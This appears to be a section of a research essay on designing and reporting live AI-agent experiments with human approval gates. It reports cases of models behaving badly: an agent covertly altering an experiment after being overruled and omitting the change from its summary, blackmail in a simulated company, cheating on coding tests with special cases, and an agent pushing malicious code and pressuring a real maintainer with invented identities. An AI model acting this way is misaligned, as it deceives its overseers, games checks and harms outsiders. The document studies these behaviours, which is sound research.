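Lynch and colleagues also built a simulated AI company where a model objected to an experiment and the project lead overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one run it reasoned that the team would restart the job if it cancelled it openly, so it should intervene subtly. The researchers had searched for a scenario that would produce this behaviour, and they didn't test a version without the overruling. But if a refusal can push an agent towards covert action, the group may see fewer bad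 proposals after a refusal because the agent has started acting without asking.

### Delays and repairs

If an agent waits three hours for an answer on each of an event's forty outbound actions and can do nothing else meanwhile, it spends five days waiting. An average also hides the longest waits. For example, an order proposed at six on Friday evening waits 63 hours for an organiser who returns at nine on Monday. If the caterer's last delivery slot is taken before then, the run fails because the organiser was away, but the results may count it as the agent's failure.

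The group can subtract recorded waiting time from the length of a run, but this doesn't undo the delay's other effects. The delivery slot is still lost, and the agent may have better information on Monday than it would have had on Friday, because more guests may have replied.

Waiting for approval also gives the agent a new way to misbehave. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, includes scenarios where the task is urgent, the person responsible is unavailable and the approval is still pending. An agent fails if it treats silence as consent or bypasses the confirmation step. This is worth testing, but an agent that needs no approval can't fail this way, so these failures aren't evidence that the agent would have misbehaved without an approval step.

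Repairs by a human proxy make the agent look more capable than it is, the opposite of the effect of delays. Suppose the agent asks a proxy to place 30 orders, and the proxy corrects the delivery address in eight of them. All 30 arrive, so the apparent success rate is 100%, but the agent got only 22 (73%) right without help.

The 73% rate is correct only if every order with a wrong address would have failed. A courier who knew the building might have delivered some of the eight anyway. The errors may also have had a single cause, such as an old office address in the agent's notes. If the first misaddressed order had failed, the agent might have updated its notes and got the other seven right, for an unaided rate of about 97%. Because the repairs were silent, the agent did not find out about the errors. To learn whether agents recover from mistakes, the group has to let some harmless ones happen.

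### Agents that expect a reviewer

Nobody seems to have tested how a live agent behaves when it knows a person must approve its purchases and emails. The available evidence concerns related questions, such as whether models act differently when they believe a situation is real.

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it calls agentic misalignment. In one simulation, a model handled a fictional company's email and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In 500 runs, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The model concluded that the situation was real in 21.4% of runs and an evaluation in 64.8%. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

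The gap doesn't show that taking the situation as real caused the blackmail. The model decided for itself in each run whether the situation was real, and whatever made it more likely to blackmail may also have made it more likely to call the situation real. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its actions. The study also didn't test the effect of approval, because the model could always send emails without asking anyone.

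Research from 2026 is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In the simulated AI company, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote that it might be in an evaluation and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't, which Lynch and colleagues regard as weak evidence either way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which artificially raising or lowering a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Models that voice such awareness often behave more safely.

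*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) came closest to testing the effect of a reviewer. It used programming tasks with an error planted in the visible tests, so a correct solution would fail and an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing a special case for the faulty test. Ghosh then added one sentence to the instructions of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and counted how often it cheated on the same 60 tasks.

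| Sentence added to the instructions | Tasks on which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Don't write special cases for the tests | 1 of 60 |

Announcing a human reviewer cut cheating by nearly three quarters without reducing the number of ordinary tasks the agent solved. But the plain rule against special cases, which didn't mention a reviewer, worked at least as well. So the notices may have worked partly by suggesting that special cases weren't allowed, rather than by suggesting that someone would check.

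The experiment also differs from sign-off because the announced review would come after the work, whereas an organiser can still stop a purchase. An agent that expects the organiser to catch mistakes might take less care and propose more bad purchases. It might also avoid proposals she would dislike, as Sonnet seemed to. The result comes from one model on coding tasks in a small study. The other two Claude models that Ghosh tested, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, rarely cheated even without a notice, so a notice could not have reduced their cheating much.

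Researchers could test the effect of approval directly by enforcing the same approval gate for every agent but telling only half of them that a person approves their purchases. People outside the experiment would have the same protection in both groups. The comparison should cover only what each agent proposes before it receives its first approval or refusal, since a refusal or a long pause would reveal the reviewer to agents that hadn't been told. If telling agents about the reviewer cut the share of runs with a bad proposal from 25% to 10%, researchers would need about 100 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

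### What ungated access revealed in July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, let agents use the open internet without requiring approval for their actions. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions similar to a human attacker's. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

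In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions targeting real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve it. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

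If the agent had needed approval to submit code to outsiders, a refusal would have ended this attempt at the first step. AISI would have learned that the agent would try to submit malicious code, but not that it would invent supporters, edit its earlier activity to look harmless when challenged, or consider continuing under a new name. AISI writes that it had not anticipated such extensive and severe behaviour, so writing a simulation of it beforehand would have been hard.

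Letting agents act without approval did not produce a reliable estimate of how often they misbehave. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort, so they were not separate incidents. One agent also left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents used, so the runs influenced each other. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. Dividing 10 by 122 gives 8%, but that figure describes this set of runs and is weak evidence about agents in general.

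Part of the burden fell on people who had never agreed to take part. The maintainer did the work of a reviewer without knowing that there was an experiment, and had to examine and reject the code under pressure from invented people. AISI's staff stopped every related evaluation, reviewed all 122 runs, and worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the security team noticed it only on 28 July, through general monitoring of network traffic.

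In response, the institute is introducing finer controls on which parts of the internet an agent can reach, and monitoring that can block an action during a run, rather than having a person approve each action. It also plans to check that the intended solution works. These measures suit an agent that needs the internet mainly for downloads. But an event agent has to write to strangers, so a network control that blocked all contact would make the experiment impossible.

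AISI then studied the incident again without contacting anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the agent from a summary of its work just before it submitted the code. A second program, which had no internet access, wrote realistic replies to the agent's actions. The researchers could then change the information about the maintainer in the summary and see whether the agent continued.

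Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample the researchers observed, even after 16 changes that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly in the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Experimenters therefore can't rely on an agent to be careful just because it has information that the people it contacts are real.

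In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 mostly behaved well when it wrote that it was in an evaluation, whereas Mythos 5 often justified its attack here by claiming that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of suspicion that could explain the difference. A model may misbehave more if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because nobody would get hurt, but less if it thinks someone is testing its conduct.

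An environment described as a simulation can also turn out to be connected to real systems. Anthropic found four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

### Methods that recover some of the realism

Researchers can still answer many questions about an agent whose actions need approval if they plan for those questions before the first run. Most of the methods for answering them depend on the proposal log, which should record the agent's proposals, what the reviewer saw, what she decided, how long she took and what message went back to the agent.

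The agent shouldn't be able to alter this record. In Ghosh's setup, the agent worked inside a sealed container, and a program outside it digitally signed a record of every tool call. Even so, a log contains only the actions that pass through it, so it omits any order the agent places through a website the log doesn't cover and any action the agent never proposes because it expects a refusal.

Asking the agent for a final report may fill some gaps. In Ghosh's study, agents admitted the special case in all 55 cheats when asked for a report afterwards. Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 without being asked. But a general request may not be enough. In the simulated AI company, Gemini left its secret change out of a routine summary and admitted it only when the project lead asked specific questions.

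The group can count every bad proposal as an outcome, whether or not the reviewer approves it, which gives the 25% in the purchase example. It should define a bad proposal before the runs start, and the person who applies the definition shouldn't know which proposals the reviewer refused. Counting repeated attempts separately can inflate the result. The small model in *LEANGUARD* had nearly twice as many blocked calls as distinct blocked actions, so counting every call would have roughly doubled its misconduct count.

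Researchers can also grade attempts by how far they go. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 simulated scenarios and used five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver harmful code. All eight models often investigated outsiders, but Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 60% of runs and GPT-5.5 never did. For the unwanted photographer, the stages might be searching, asking for a quote and proposing a deposit. Researchers can't tell from a count of attempts whether an attempt would have succeeded, how much harm it would have done, or whether the agent would have reversed it.

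The group can separately analyse the part of each run before the first refusal, when no refusal has yet influenced the agent. This discards a lot of data. If a reviewer wrongly refuses 5.9% of necessary actions, as Yan's participants did, only about 9% of flawless runs with forty such actions would finish without a refusal, and half would be cut off by the twelfth action.

The longest runs are also not typical, because agents that make early mistakes drop out of the analysis first. The error rate in the later weeks therefore comes mainly from the better-behaved agents. The reviewer also influences the early part of a run, because the agent has already waited for approvals and may know she is there.

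When the organiser refuses an order, the software can send the agent a realistic scripted confirmation instead of reporting the refusal, and let the agent continue. The group then sees whether the agent notices that it ordered 300 sandwiches. But the agent now has false information, and if it still has its real mailbox, it may tell the speaker about a dinner that doesn't exist. It is safer to copy the run at the moment of the refusal and continue the copy with no outside access, much as AISI did when it restarted its agent from a summary.

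Scripted replies can't show how a real caterer or speaker would have reacted, and the agent may recognise them as fake. In simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. The researchers left Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident for this reason.

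Test recognition also makes it hard to tell whether newer models have improved. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in a test of its conduct. Its successor Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver harmful code in 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5 in none, but Anthropic's newer models also suspected such a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would remain outside a test. They still advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation, because models sometimes suspect one in real use too.

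A group can check its own scripts before relying on them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes collecting records of the institute's everyday use of Claude Code and asking models to tell them apart from test records. The event group could likewise ask models to tell real emails from caterers apart from scripted ones. Realistic emails won't help if the task itself looks like a test. According to the case study, this is partly unavoidable for high-stakes situations that models rarely meet in practice.

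If a human assistant records the agent's exact requests alongside the orders placed, the group can calculate the 73% for the requests as well as the 100% for the orders. Someone else should compare a sample of the two, because people may not notice their own corrections. The comparison still can't show what would have happened if the eight misaddressed orders had been placed unchanged.

**Gating only irreversible actions.** *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each tool and task. The event group could let the agent book a room that it can cancel for free, but hold non-refundable payments and messages to strangers for approval. The group would then see the real consequences of the bookings and how the agent recovers from mistakes. It would not learn this about the gated actions, which have the most serious consequences. Even a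 free cancellation takes some of the venue's time, so the group also needs to limit how many bookings the agent can make.

### What a paper should report about its approvals

Published accounts, including those of Project Vend and the Zurich study, often leave out how many actions the reviewers refused, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers prevented.

A paper on a live agent experiment should report:

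- which actions needed approval, whether software enforced it, and any actions that got past the gate
- who reviewed the actions, whether they belonged to the research team, what they were told to refuse, and what the approval prompt showed them
- the exact words that told the agent about the reviewer, or the fact that nothing did
- how many actions the agent proposed, and how many of them the reviewer approved, edited, refused or left unanswered
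- how many of the approved and refused actions were bad, according to someone who didn't know the decisions
- the usual and longest waiting times, and what happened when nobody answered
- what the agent received after a refusal, and whether it tried the same thing again
- what human proxies corrected, with success rates before and after the corrections

The main result should include both the rate of bad purchases proposed and the rate completed. For the 40 invented runs, the abstract could state that agents proposed a bad purchase in ten runs (25%), a reviewer from the research team refused six, and four (10%) went through. If the agents knew about the reviewer, the abstract should mention that too, because the 25% might have been different if they hadn't known.
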